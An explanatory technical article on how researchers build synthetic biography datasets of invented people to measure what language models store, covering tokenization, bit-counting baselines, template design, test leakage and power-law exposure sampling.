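# Synthetic Biography Datasets for Measuring Factual Knowledge in Language Models, and the Limits of First-Token Accuracy

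## Why researchers invent people to test what a model knows

A synthetic biography dataset is a collection of short texts about people who do not exist. A program gives each person a name, picks a birth date, a birth city, a university, an employer and a few other details at random, and writes them out in ordinary sentences. Researchers train a language model on these texts and then check which details it can produce. Because the details are random, the model can't work them out from other facts. A correct answer was either stored during training or guessed, and the odds of a lucky guess are easy to calculate.

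The method comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, September 2023), which used biographies of 100,000 invented people. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to track learning as it happens. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) adds a second group of invented people to study how later training affects a model's knowledge. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, November 2026) used invented people to test whether a kind of arithmetic that takes less compute slows the learning of rare facts.

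### How a language model learns and answers

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that if the list held only whole words, a rare word or new name would be missing from it and would be replaced by a generic "unknown" marker. Most models therefore use single tokens for common words and build other words from several tokens. For example, "Boston" may be one token, while an unusual surname may take four.

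Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token on its list comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. It can also draw at random according to the probabilities, which makes the prose livelier but can give different answers to the same prompt. Because this variation makes recall harder to test, testers usually look at the top prediction.

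The model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, which contain no facts about anybody. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The long first phase of training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning starts with already trained weights and continues training them on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, such as questions with their answers.

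Training lowers the cross-entropy, which for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* was 1, the cross-entropy is zero. If *p* was one half, it is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Choosing one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. This is between seven and eight because seven yes-or-no questions can separate 128 cities and eight can separate 256. Papers that use natural logarithms report cross-entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

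Suppose a dataset draws each person's birth city evenly from a list of 200. A model that has learned the list but nothing about any individual can do no better than give each city a probability of 1/200, for an average cross-entropy of 7.6 bits. If the average over the whole population falls below this baseline, the model must have stored something about particular people. Zucchet and colleagues use this comparison to identify when their models begin to acquire knowledge. When a city name takes several tokens, they add up the tokens' cross-entropies so the baseline still applies to the whole name.

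### Why models trained on the web make poor test subjects

Testing what a model knows doesn't strictly require invented people. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested existing models on real facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In one sentence, the blank was the native language of Mammootty, an Indian film actor. BERT, a model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, correctly ranked Malayalam first, but it is hard to say what that correct answer is evidence of.

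A model that correctly answers a question about a real person may have guessed from the name. *E-BERT* (2019) illustrates this with a person who is asked for the native language of two French actors. They get Jean Marais right, but answer "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi because his name sounds Italian, which casts doubt on whether they knew the first answer either. BERT behaved in the same way. Such guesses are often right for real people, since people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian.

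Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had often used as examples of recall. They judged that 510 were likely to rest on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorized the facts. Both figures are estimates, because a model may not use a shortcut that is available to it, and because they measured obscurity by Wikipedia page views, which only approximate how often the training text mentions a subject. Still, if even half of the 510 were judged correctly, the model completed at least a fifth of this standard collection of "known" facts without recalling them.

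Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the test question itself appears in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's example is Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model that names the right town may have extracted it from a biography of Lincoln, or it may have learned it from a quiz page that gave the same question and its answer. Researchers could delete such questions from the data and train again, but they would have to catch every rewording, including versions in French or broken English, and closely related questions such as which city Lincoln grew up in.

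Recent work on programming tests shows how hard it is to remove reworded test questions from training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, for items equivalent to test problems but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of small programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems in a harder set called CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these rewordings. Rewordings of a short question about a person's birthplace may be easier or harder to find than those of a programming exercise. Still, there is little reason to expect the filters to do well on them, because most look for overlapping strings of characters or words, which a paraphrase can avoid entirely.

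Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The remaining problem is that it is hard to count how often a fact appears in real text, and researchers need that count to measure how many times a model must be trained on a fact to learn it. *LMEnt* (2025) lists the substitutes that earlier researchers used: the number of documents that mention an entity, the number of times two terms appear together, and the frequency of short word sequences. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its subject and object appear in the same sentence. That rule counts "Lincoln's family left Hodgenville when he was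 small" as a statement that Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, but misses "He was born there in 1809" because the sentence names neither Lincoln nor Hodgenville.

Counting is also difficult because one person or place can appear under several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) has to allow for this in its counts, and it leaves out everything with a count of zero, because a zero may mean only that the software failed to link a name to the person or place it refers to. The best counts so far are probably those in *LUMOS* (2026), which searches the entire pretraining text of OLMo 2, another open model, and counts strings exactly. But these counts still miss sentences that convey a fact without using the string.

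### What an invented biography looks like

This made-up example follows the usual pattern, with one sentence for each of six attributes. The arrow marks where the model has to produce the value.

> Orla Denham Voss celebrates her birthday on ▸ June 14, 1987. Orla Denham Voss hails from ▸ Tucson. Orla Denham Voss studied at ▸ Rice University. Orla Denham Voss majored in ▸ Geology. Orla Denham Voss works for ▸ Siemens. Orla Denham Voss lives in ▸ Osaka.

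To test whether a model knows which university an invented person attended, a researcher gives it the words "Orla Denham Voss studied at" and looks at what it predicts next. The prompt identifies both the person and the attribute before the model has to predict the answer. Zucchet and colleagues checked their sentence patterns by hand for this property. A sentence such as "Tucson is the city Orla Denham Voss hails from" would not work, because the city comes before anything that identifies the attribute, so even a model with perfect knowledge could not reliably predict it.

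Invented biographies avoid most of the problems with web text. The name gives no clue to the university, because the program chose the two independently. Lu and Zhang also make up the words, so one of their people, Lunsawi MVorbel LOrlochefen, went to UKami University. No quiz page about Orla Voss exists, and if the model trains from scratch, the researcher has a complete list of its training data. The researcher also sets how many times her biography appears. The models can be small, too. Lu and Zhang trained all of theirs on a single consumer graphics card, so people outside the large laboratories can run this sort of experiment.

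Training from scratch matters more than it may seem, because researchers who add invented material to a model already trained on web text have to show that the material was new to it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) generated names with another model and discarded any that occurred in GPT-2's training text. For *FICTIONALQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues wrote realistic articles about fictional events. They had a strong model try their questions without the articles and marked those it could answer, so that these could be left out of the multiple-choice tests. Even then, some of their results suggested that models were learning the general character of the fictional texts rather than the individual facts. In a realistic story, one detail makes another more likely. Drawing details independently at random avoids this problem.

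### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

A model that completes "Orla Denham Voss studied at" with "Rice University" may have stored a fact about a person, or it may have stored only a string of words. Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as what a model retains from its training texts "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered", and they use memorization for what is tied to particular training texts. For example, remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorization, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is knowledge. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make a similar distinction between verbatim and factual memorization.

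Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model may complete a sentence about Lincoln's birthplace word for word and yet fail when asked which city he was born in. A person using the model needs it to answer the question.

A test can distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a memorized sentence by changing how the fact is expressed. Zucchet and colleagues withhold some sentence patterns for each person from training and measure recall only on those. If the model never saw "studied at" in a sentence about Orla Voss, it cannot complete that sentence by repeating one from training. Allen-Zhu and Li change the form further, from biographies to questions. They fine-tune the model on questions and answers about half of the people, then ask the same kinds of question about the other half, whose facts the model has seen only in biographies. This test is closer to their definition of knowledge extraction,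 but it needs a round of fine-tuning for every measurement. Zucchet and colleagues wanted to measure recall throughout training and found that this would take too much compute. Their own test is less demanding because the unseen sentence is still a biography sentence.

Some studies test the model with the same sentence patterns it was trained on. Lu and Zhang's prompts, for example, use one of the five patterns from training. If the program is equally likely to pick each pattern, a person whose biography appears eight times has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of having appeared in the same sentence used in the test. This may not matter much for comparing two ways of training, which is Lu and Zhang's purpose, but it would matter a good deal for a claim that the model could answer questions about these people.

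Anyone building such a test has to decide which attributes to generate, how many possible values each can take, and how much to vary the wording. They also have to decide how often to show each person, since real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever, and how to score the answers. Lu and Zhang's main score counts a fact as recalled if the model's top prediction is the first token of the value, so "Rice" would be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li accept an answer to a question only if it matches in full.

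## Generating the people and writing their biographies

Most later work copies bioS, the collection of 100,000 invented people that Allen-Zhu and Li built for *Physics of Language Models*. A short program draws each person's name and attributes and puts them into templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for the name and the value. Nearly every line of that program affects what a score means. Some poor choices are easy to miss because they raise the score instead of visibly breaking the test.

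### Names

A bioS name combines a first name from a list of 400, a middle name from another list of 400 and a last name from a list of 1,000, which allows 160 million full names. The program rejects any full name it has already used. Without this check, about 31 pairs of people would share a name, because 100,000 people form about five billion pairs and each pair has a 1 in 160 million chance of matching.

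Thirty-one pairs of people with the same name would be too few to notice in the results. But in a 2024 follow-up on how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li use up to 20 million people. At that size, about 12 percent of the population would share a full name with somebody else. If two people with the same name attended different universities, a prompt asking where that person studied could refer to either of them. Recall would level off below 100 percent, and the shortfall would look like a limit of the model.

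Short name lists also make the task harder in a useful way, because the model has to combine the first, middle, and last names to find the right person. In a population of 100,000, about 100 people have each last name and about 250 have each first name. About 22 percent of people share both their first and last names with someone else. Zucchet and colleagues use somewhat longer lists (900 for first and middle names, 1,000 for last names) and summarize earlier findings on how models combine the parts of a name. A model processes text in a series of layers. An early layer collects the parts at the name's last token, and later layers use the result to look up the facts.

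The smallest dataset discussed here avoids this difficulty. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed a model with a secret key that unlocks extra abilities, and used 400 invented people to test whether facts could be kept inaccessible without the key. Each person has only a first name, which no one else in the dataset shares. That is enough for their purpose, but because one word identifies each person, we learn little from the test about how a model separates people with similar names.

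### Attributes and the information they carry

The bioS program draws a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, each with equal probability from a fixed list. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, and days stop at 28 so that every date exists. Zucchet and colleagues allow days up to 31, which occasionally produces impossible dates such as February 31. This should do little harm, since the model has no prior knowledge of the calendar.

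A value drawn uniformly at random from *n* possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits. Because the program draws the attributes independently, the total for one person is the sum of the bits for each attribute.

| Attribute | bioS: possible values | bioS: bits | Zucchet and colleagues: possible values | Zucchet and colleagues: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 | 16.04 | 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 | 16.18 |
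| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 | 800 | 9.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 | 500 | 8.97 |
| City of work (bioS) or residence | follows from employer | 0 | 800 | 9.64 |
| Total per person | | 46.6 | | 58.7 |

A bioS person therefore carries about 46.6 bits, and the whole population of 100,000 about 4.7 million bits, or 580 kilobytes. Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity paper gives 47.6 bits for what looks like the same dataset. The difference is the pronoun. The program assigns each person one at random, and the capacity paper counts two possibilities, which adds exactly one bit. (The original dataset also used "they". With three pronouns the extra would be 1.6 bits.)

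Neither figure includes the names, which the capacity paper counts separately. A model that has learned the population has also learned which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names occur in it, and the paper's formula gives log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or about 10.6 bits per person, for this. Two papers' bits per person are directly comparable only if both totals treat the names and the pronoun the same way.

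Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies into web text to see how small a share of the mixture a model can still learn from. Their dataset, SynBio, keeps the name lists of bioS and its first five attributes. The lists of possible values are long, so a model that guesses one value from each list is rarely right. It gets the whole value right 0.5 percent of the time for cities, 0.33 percent for universities, 1 percent for majors, 0.38 percent for employers and almost never for birth dates, an average of 0.44 percent.

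The guess baseline helps interpret low scores. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters scored 0.51 percent, so it had learned the lists but almost nothing about the people. A larger model trained on web text alone scored 0.00 percent, below the baseline, because it had not learned what the lists contain.

List length also affects how hard a fact is to learn. When biographies made up 40 percent of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model got 51 percent of majors and 46 percent of birth cities right, but only 17 percent of birth dates. An average over attributes hides these differences, and two datasets with different lists can give different averages for equally good models, so any description of the test should include the lists.

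The description also has to be right. Gu and colleagues describe SynBio's birth years as "100 years spanning 1900–2099", but that span contains 200 years. Each person carries 45.6 bits if there are 100 possible years, or 46.6 bits if there are 200. The difference doesn't change their conclusions, but a baseline calculated from the description could be off by one bit. Counting the distinct dates in the generated data would show which number is correct.

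Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographical details with random codes so that they could vary the amount of information more freely. In this dataset, bioD, each person has *K* attributes with names such as "ID 7". Each attribute has its own list of *D* random strings, each *L* tokens long, and a value consists of *C* strings from that list. Each person's attributes contain *K* × *C* × log₂ *D* bits. With six attributes, one string per value and lists of 1,000 strings, this is 6 × 9.97, or about 60 bits.

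In bioD the model also has to learn the lists, since the strings in them are random. If each string is four tokens long and the alphabet has 100 tokens, the six lists together contain about 100,000 bits, while the facts about 100,000 people contain about six million. The lists are therefore a small part of what the model must learn, unless the population is small. Allen-Zhu and Li varied *K* and *C* from 1 to 50 and *D* from 10 to 10,000, which would be impossible with real universities. However, the text looks nothing like a biography, with a single template for every fact.

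### Real words, invented words and round numbers

bioS uses real universities and companies. For a model that trains only on biographies this makes no difference, because it has never read anything else about Stanford and the word is only a label. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't check whether the details fit together, so a person's major may have nothing to do with the employer's business.

Real names, such as "Stanford University", matter more when researchers mix the biographies into web text. A model that has seen that name thousands of times elsewhere may learn facts that involve it faster or slower than facts about a college it has hardly seen, so recall could vary for reasons unrelated to how often each person appears. Real names don't make guessing easier, because the program is still equally likely to pick each university. Web text might also mention a real person who shares an invented person's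 name.

In their web-text experiments, Lu and Zhang avoid both problems by using invented words. In their biography-only experiments, every word is one token, so the model predicts a birth city such as CWirapa in one step. They leave birth dates in their ordinary form.

El Feghali and colleagues give each person a salary between $25,000 and $425,000 and deliberately do not restrict it to round numbers. If every salary were a multiple of $1,000, there would be 401 possibilities (8.6 bits), and every answer would end in 000. Allowing any whole-dollar amount gives about 400,000 possibilities (18.6 bits).

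Round-number salaries would distort partial scores the most. El Feghali and colleagues also report the fraction of a value's tokens that the model gets right, and a model that always ends with "000" would get partial credit without having learned anyone's salary. Even with their precaution, a model can get the comma in $83,472 right without having learned the salary if the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) makes the comma a separate token. One way to detect such tokens is to test the model on people who weren't in its training data. If it gets a token right for most of them, predicting that token doesn't require knowledge of the person.

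### Keeping facts independent

The sixth bioS attribute, the city where a person works, depends on the employer instead of being drawn independently like the others. The program uses the city of the employer's headquarters, so everybody at Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park. Once the employer is known, the work city adds no information, so it contributes zero bits in the table.

It is also much easier to guess than the other attributes. About 36 of the 263 companies are headquartered in New York, so a model that always answers "New York, NY" is right 13.7 percent of the time. Including this attribute raises the average whole-value guess score from 0.44 percent to about 2.7 percent. If a paper reports only an average over all six attributes, a score a few points above zero may come entirely from guessing New York.

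A model can give the correct work city in two ways. It may have connected the city with the person, or it may know the person's employer and where the 263 headquarters are. When a test prompt includes the sentence about the employer, the second way requires no knowledge of the person. Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy was lowest for work city when questions gave only the person's name. They explain that the model had linked the city to the company, since the company usually came first.

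Dependent facts are useful for studying such inferences, but they complicate a test of stored facts, and later datasets mostly dropped them. SynBio has no work city. Zucchet and colleagues replace it with a place of residence drawn independently of the employer, while Lu and Zhang keep the work city but also draw it independently.

Even when the program draws attributes independently, the order of the sentences can link them in what the model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a version of bioS in which the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, while the three pairs could appear in any order. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. It predicted the major considerably better after the university had appeared. The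 model had learned the major partly by associating it with the preceding university in that person's biography, and had not fully attached it to the name. Showing each person in five differently worded biographies reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

El Feghali and colleagues' data contains another kind of link. No two people share a profession, a hobby or a salary, so any one of these facts identifies the person. Their test gives the model three statements about someone and asks for the fourth. A model could ignore the name and use "calligraphy" in the prompt to predict the salary that appeared with it in training. In bioS, about 380 people work for each employer, so the employer alone is almost no help in predicting the other facts.

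Facts that connect people are harder still to control. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, tested whether a classifier could tell which invented people a model had seen in fine-tuning. The experiment needs people whose biographies the model never saw, but each biography includes a street address and the name of a housemate, who lives at the same address. If the housemate's biography is in the training data, it can reveal the address of the person left out. Suslov acknowledges that leaving out a biography does not guarantee that its names and values are missing from the other training examples. A generator that creates households should probably withhold whole households. Otherwise the training data will include facts about some of the "unseen" people, and the model will appear to know facts that were supposedly withheld from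 it.

### Writing the sentences

For each attribute, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote about 50 templates, from 46 for birth dates to 52 for majors. Some are plain ("was born on") and some are rather strange ("has his annual celebration on"). Picking one template for each of the six attributes gives about 13 billion ways to word a biography, and shuffling the sentences multiplies that by 720.

The versions of the dataset differ in how much of this variety they include for each person. In the most basic one, "bioS single", the program picks six templates once for each person and keeps the sentences in a fixed order. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the others start with a pronoun. The biographies average 73 tokens, and in the main experiments the model trained on each one about 540 times. Allen-Zhu and Li compared this version with 15 others that add variety by including two or five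 biographies per person, shuffling the sentences, repeating the full name in every sentence, or combining these changes.

Their capacity paper picks new templates and a new order each time a person appears. There are trillions of possible texts, so the same biography will almost never appear twice, even after 1,000 exposures. Zucchet and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Lu and Zhang also write a new biography for each exposure.

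Fresh text prevents the model from relying on one memorized passage, and its variety largely determines whether the model can later answer questions about the facts. Fresh text may also save model capacity. In a fixed text, the choice of templates is random information, about 34 bits per person for "bioS single" (log₂ of 13 billion). A model that memorized every biography word for word would store nearly as much about the wording as about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on fixed text stored slightly less knowledge than those trained on fresh text, and attributed this to capacity spent on sentence structure. The loss was small, so the models trained on fixed text had probably learned only part of the wording.

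Zucchet and colleagues tested how much variety is necessary by training models with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training templates per person for each attribute, with and without shuffled sentences. They concluded that shuffling is crucial and that some variety in the templates is also needed. The importance of shuffling fits with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on paired sentences, since a fixed order lets the model predict each value from the ones before it.

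The result is less helpful for deciding how many templates to write. Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of templates per person, but not the size of the shared pool of 25. Even when Orla Voss appeared with a single template, the model would still have seen the others in other people's biographies. Lu and Zhang's dataset and SynBio each have only five templates per attribute for the whole population, and we can't tell from this experiment whether five is enough.

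Whether biographies repeat the person's name or use pronouns matters because training programs usually join many biographies into one long text and cut it into windows of fixed length. The capacity paper cuts at random points into windows of 512 tokens, which hold about seven biographies, so roughly one biography in seven is split across two windows. If the later sentences of a split biography start with "She", the second part doesn't identify the person, and the number of exposures slightly overstates how often the model could connect those facts with the name. Repeating the full name avoids this for every sentence that stays whole, and it also makes each sentence a complete test prompt. Zucchet and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Lu and Zhang all repeat the name, although Zucchet and colleagues suspect that pronouns would work about as well when the text is varied and shuffled.

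### Biographies written by a language model

Real biographies are not written as six stock sentences, so the findings would be of little interest if they depended on that format.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a second dataset, bioR, about the same 100,000 people. They gave each person's details to a version of Llama, Meta's language model, and prompted it to write a biography of about 50 words. If an attribute was missing, they prompted it again. The biographies are about as long as the template versions (72 tokens on average), but they read like ordinary prose and present the facts in varying order. Llama also added details that weren't requested, such as a husband and three children for Nicole Kevin Pratt and an internship with Senator Chuck Schumer for Hunter Bennett Kenny, who was born in 2033.

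The main results were much the same with template text and with Llama's text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half with template text, and 77.7 percent with Llama's text. In another experiment, they tested the model on people who had only one biography each. Adding another 100,000 people with five biographies each to the training data raised the model's score on the original group from 4.4 to 86.8 percent with template text, and from 10.0 to 76.3 percent with Llama's text.

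In the capacity paper, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparison with 40 Llama-written biographies per person. The models stored at most about two bits per parameter, only slightly less than with templates. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to the irrelevant details that Llama added.

This is good evidence that stock phrases don't explain the findings. Scores with Llama's text are somewhat lower, and the question-answering experiments required a larger model for it (302 million parameters against 124 million), so realistic wording makes the task harder. But bioR is realistic only in its wording. The facts are still independent random draws, and every text contains six of them in a short paragraph about one person, whereas on the web a person's university may come up once in a long article about something else.

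Realistic wording also makes recall harder to score. Llama writes "Maryland" where the list has "MD", and sometimes "MIT" where the list has the full name, so a program that looks for the exact value will miss some correct statements. Worse, the text can give away the answer. One biography begins by calling Johnathan Charles Wade "a successful insurance agent who works for", and the next word is Allstate, an insurance company. A model that knew nothing about Wade but had learned which companies go with insurance would guess his employer correctly far more often than one time in 263. Templates don't have this problem, which is a good reason to run the main measurements on template text and use a dataset like bioR to check that the conclusions also hold for realistic text.

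### Preparing the test sentences

Zucchet and colleagues had to rewrite the bioS templates for their test so that the name and the attribute come before the value. They also changed when the program inserts the value. Normally a program fills in the template and then splits the sentence into tokens, but a tokenizer may join the end of a value to the punctuation after it, so that "1990." becomes one token. The same birth year would then be a different token at the end of a sentence than in the middle, and a model that correctly predicted "1990" could be marked wrong.

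Their program tokenizes the template while the slots still hold placeholders, then inserts the tokens for the name and the value, so each value has the same tokens in every sentence. A quick way to find inconsistent tokenization in an existing dataset is to collect all the token sequences for one value and see whether there is more than one.

The sequences will still differ between tokenizers. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-2's tokenizer may treat a year such as 1991 as one token, while Llama's splits it into four digits. A model using Llama's tokenizer then has to make four correct predictions to give the same year. This is another reason to sum the cross-entropy over a whole value, and to be careful when comparing per-token scores across tokenizers.

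For each person and attribute, Zucchet and colleagues randomly pick 20 of the 25 sentence templates for training and hold out the other five for testing. Because they choose separately for each person, any given template still appears in training for about 51,000 of the 64,000 people in their standard population. If "hails from" is held out for Orla Voss, for example, the model has still learned what the phrase means from other people's biographies.

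If the same five templates were instead held out of training for every person, the model might fail because it had never seen the phrase "hails from", even though it had learned where Orla Voss was born. The score would be too low because the test would treat unfamiliar wording as a missing fact. A reader can check for this by seeing whether accuracy varies a lot between the test templates.

Gu and colleagues test with the same five templates they train on. In a typical run each person appears about 100 times, so the model has almost certainly seen every test sentence with its answer. El Feghali and colleagues' test is even easier. They use one template per attribute and train on all 24 possible orders of the four statements, so every test prompt is an exact copy of training text.

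These tests are easy to pass, so failures are more informative than successes. A model that can't finish a sentence it has read many times surely doesn't know the fact. The most striking results from Gu and colleagues and from El Feghali and colleagues are both failures of this kind. Gu and colleagues' models learned almost nothing when biographies made up too small a part of the training mixture. El Feghali and colleagues' model recalled none of the 400 people's facts without the key. It recalled all of them with the key, but that shows only that it could complete the text it was trained on.

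## Choosing how often each person appears: power-law sampling

The simplest synthetic dataset gives every person the same number of biographies, but researchers who want to study how models learn rare facts need some people to appear more often than others. A common method is power-law sampling. The researcher numbers the people from 1 to *N*, and each time the program writes a biography, it picks person *i* with probability

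*p*ᵢ = *i*^(−α) / Σⱼ *j*^(−α)

The sum runs over all *N* people and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *i* is the person's frequency rank, and the exponent α sets how unequal the frequencies are. With α = 0, everyone is equally likely to appear. With α = 1, which is Zipf's law, person 2 appears half as often as person 1, person 3 a third as often, and so on.

A person's rank must be independent of their other details. If the program sorted people by university before numbering them, the most frequent people would all have attended the same university, and a model could do well on them by guessing. Numbering people in the order they were created avoids this, because the program draws each person's details independently.

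### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people and the program writes 1,000,000 biographies with α = 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 is about 9.79, so each biography has a 1/9.79 probability of describing person 1, who appears about 102,000 times. Person 100 appears about 1,020 times and person 10,000 about 10 times. The top 100 people, one percent of the population, account for 53 percent of the biographies.

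| α | Exposures at rank 1 | Exposures at rank 100 | Exposures at rank 10,000 | Share of data about the top 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5,040 | 504 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 20,000 | 795 | 32 | 21% |
| 1 | 102,000 | 1,020 | 10 | 53% |

Exposure counts depend on the number of people and the number of biographies as well as the exponent, so a description of the dataset needs all three. With 100,000 people instead of 10,000 and everything else the same, the rarest person would have 0.8 expected exposures, and about 19 percent of people would never appear. If the average accuracy included those missing people, even a model that learned every biography it saw would score little better than 81 percent.

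### How well a power law matches real text

Zipf's law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who used it to describe word counts. In a long text, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The same curve is widely used to model how often facts appear, but there is less evidence that facts follow it than its wide use suggests.

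*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) sets α = 1 in a test of how many random facts a small model can store. It describes real fact distributions as "typically Zipf-like" but cites no measurement. Zucchet and colleagues argue only that real data can be much less balanced than a uniform distribution. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which also uses invented facts, lists in its references a 2000 *Science* article titled "Power-law distribution of the world wide web", but that article is about the web's structure, not how often texts state a fact.

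Some real facts almost certainly appear far more often than others, and models trained on web text do recall common facts better than rare ones. The exact shape of the distribution is less certain. One could count facts in a real corpus and plot the logarithm of each count against the logarithm of its rank, where a power law would appear as a straight line with slope −α. But the counting problems described earlier are worst for the rare facts that these experiments are about, since missing two mentions out of three makes the count three times too small. It therefore seems better to vary α than to defend any one value as realistic. If a result holds at both α = 0.5 and α = 1, it doesn't depend much on which value is closer to the truth.

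### Two averages that can disagree

Suppose the model in the worked example recalls every fact about people with at least 20 expected exposures and nothing about anyone else. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The model then recalls the facts about ranks 1 to 5,108, which is 51 percent of the people, so it scores 51 percent on a test that picks everyone with equal probability. If the test picks people with the same probabilities as in training, the same model scores 93 percent, because most of the questions are about the people who appeared most often.

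Both figures are correct. The per-person average measures how much of the population the model has stored. The frequency-weighted average estimates how often the model would be right about a fact taken from text like its training data, which may be closer to what a user experiences. If a report gives only one number and doesn't say which average it is, a reader who assumes the other could misjudge the model's accuracy by 42 points.

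The choice of average matters even more when comparing two training methods. If a better method cut the exposures needed from 20 to 10, the model would know all 10,000 people. The per-person average would rise by 49 points, but the frequency-weighted average would rise by only 7. Validation loss, the cross-entropy on text kept out of training, has the same weakness if the validation text has the same distribution as the training text. In one of Lu and Zhang's datasets, the most frequent ninth of the people account for half of all value tokens, so the loss is a poor measure of how well the model knows the rest. Lu and Zhang therefore measured rare facts separately when they studied 4-bit training.

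Zucchet and colleagues test every person equally often, even when the number of times each person appears in training follows a power law. This matters for their main result, because weighting the test by training frequency would almost automatically make unequal training data look better.

Even a clearly labelled average doesn't show how recall varies across people. A score of 51 percent could mean that the model knows about half the people perfectly and nothing about the rest, or that it knows about half the facts about everyone. To show more of this variation, a tester can group people by exposure count (for example, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63) and report the recall and the number of people in each group. From these figures, a reader can calculate the per-person average exactly and the frequency-weighted average approximately.

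### Ways to set the exposure counts

Random power-law draws are the easiest to program, but they fix only the expected number of exposures. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. For person 1 in the worked example, that is about 0.3 percent of the expected number. For person 10,000, who has about 10 expected exposures, it is about 3 exposures, or roughly 30 percent. Around 6 percent of people with 10 expected exposures would appear five times or fewer, and around 10 percent would appear 15 times or more. Sorting people by expected exposures therefore groups together people whose actual counts differ threefold. The program can avoid this by recording how often each person actually appeared.

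Random draws also leave few people to test at high exposure counts. In the worked example, half the population has between 10 and 20 expected exposures, but only 51 people have between 1,000 and 2,000. With six attributes each, that gives 306 facts, and at still higher counts there are only a handful of people. The design is better suited to questions about the whole distribution, such as whether unequal data speeds up learning, than to measuring recall precisely at each exposure count.

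Basareh and colleagues used a fixed replication rule instead. Their facts are bare triples of a subject, a relation and an object, like (Paris, capital_of, France) but with the object chosen at random. Every training step uses the same batch, which contains all the facts, and fact *i* appears in it

max(1, ⌈*k* × *p*ᵢ⌉) times, with *k* = 1/*p*_N

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and *p*_N is the probability of the rarest fact. With α = 1, the formula reduces to *N*/*i*, rounded up. Their largest power-law dataset has 12,480 facts, so the most common fact appears 12,480 times per batch and the rarest once. The batch holds about 132,000 examples, more than ten times as many as if each fact appeared once. They stopped at that size because of this growth.

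Rounding up distorts the rare end of the curve. Every fact in the rarer half except the rarest appears exactly twice, although the unrounded values fall from 2 to 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number would follow the power law more closely.

Fixed batches were a better choice than random draws for finding the smallest model that could store every fact. With random batches, a single unlucky one could set training back so far that it ended before the model had learned everything, making the model look too small when it wasn't. With fixed batches, the smallest successful models were considerably smaller, and the results varied less between runs. A fixed rule suits any experiment in which a failure has to mean that the model lacked capacity.

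The same idea works for biographies. The program multiplies each *p*ᵢ by the planned number of biographies, rounds the result, writes that many fresh texts about the person, and then shuffles all the texts. This keeps the power law and gives exact counts.

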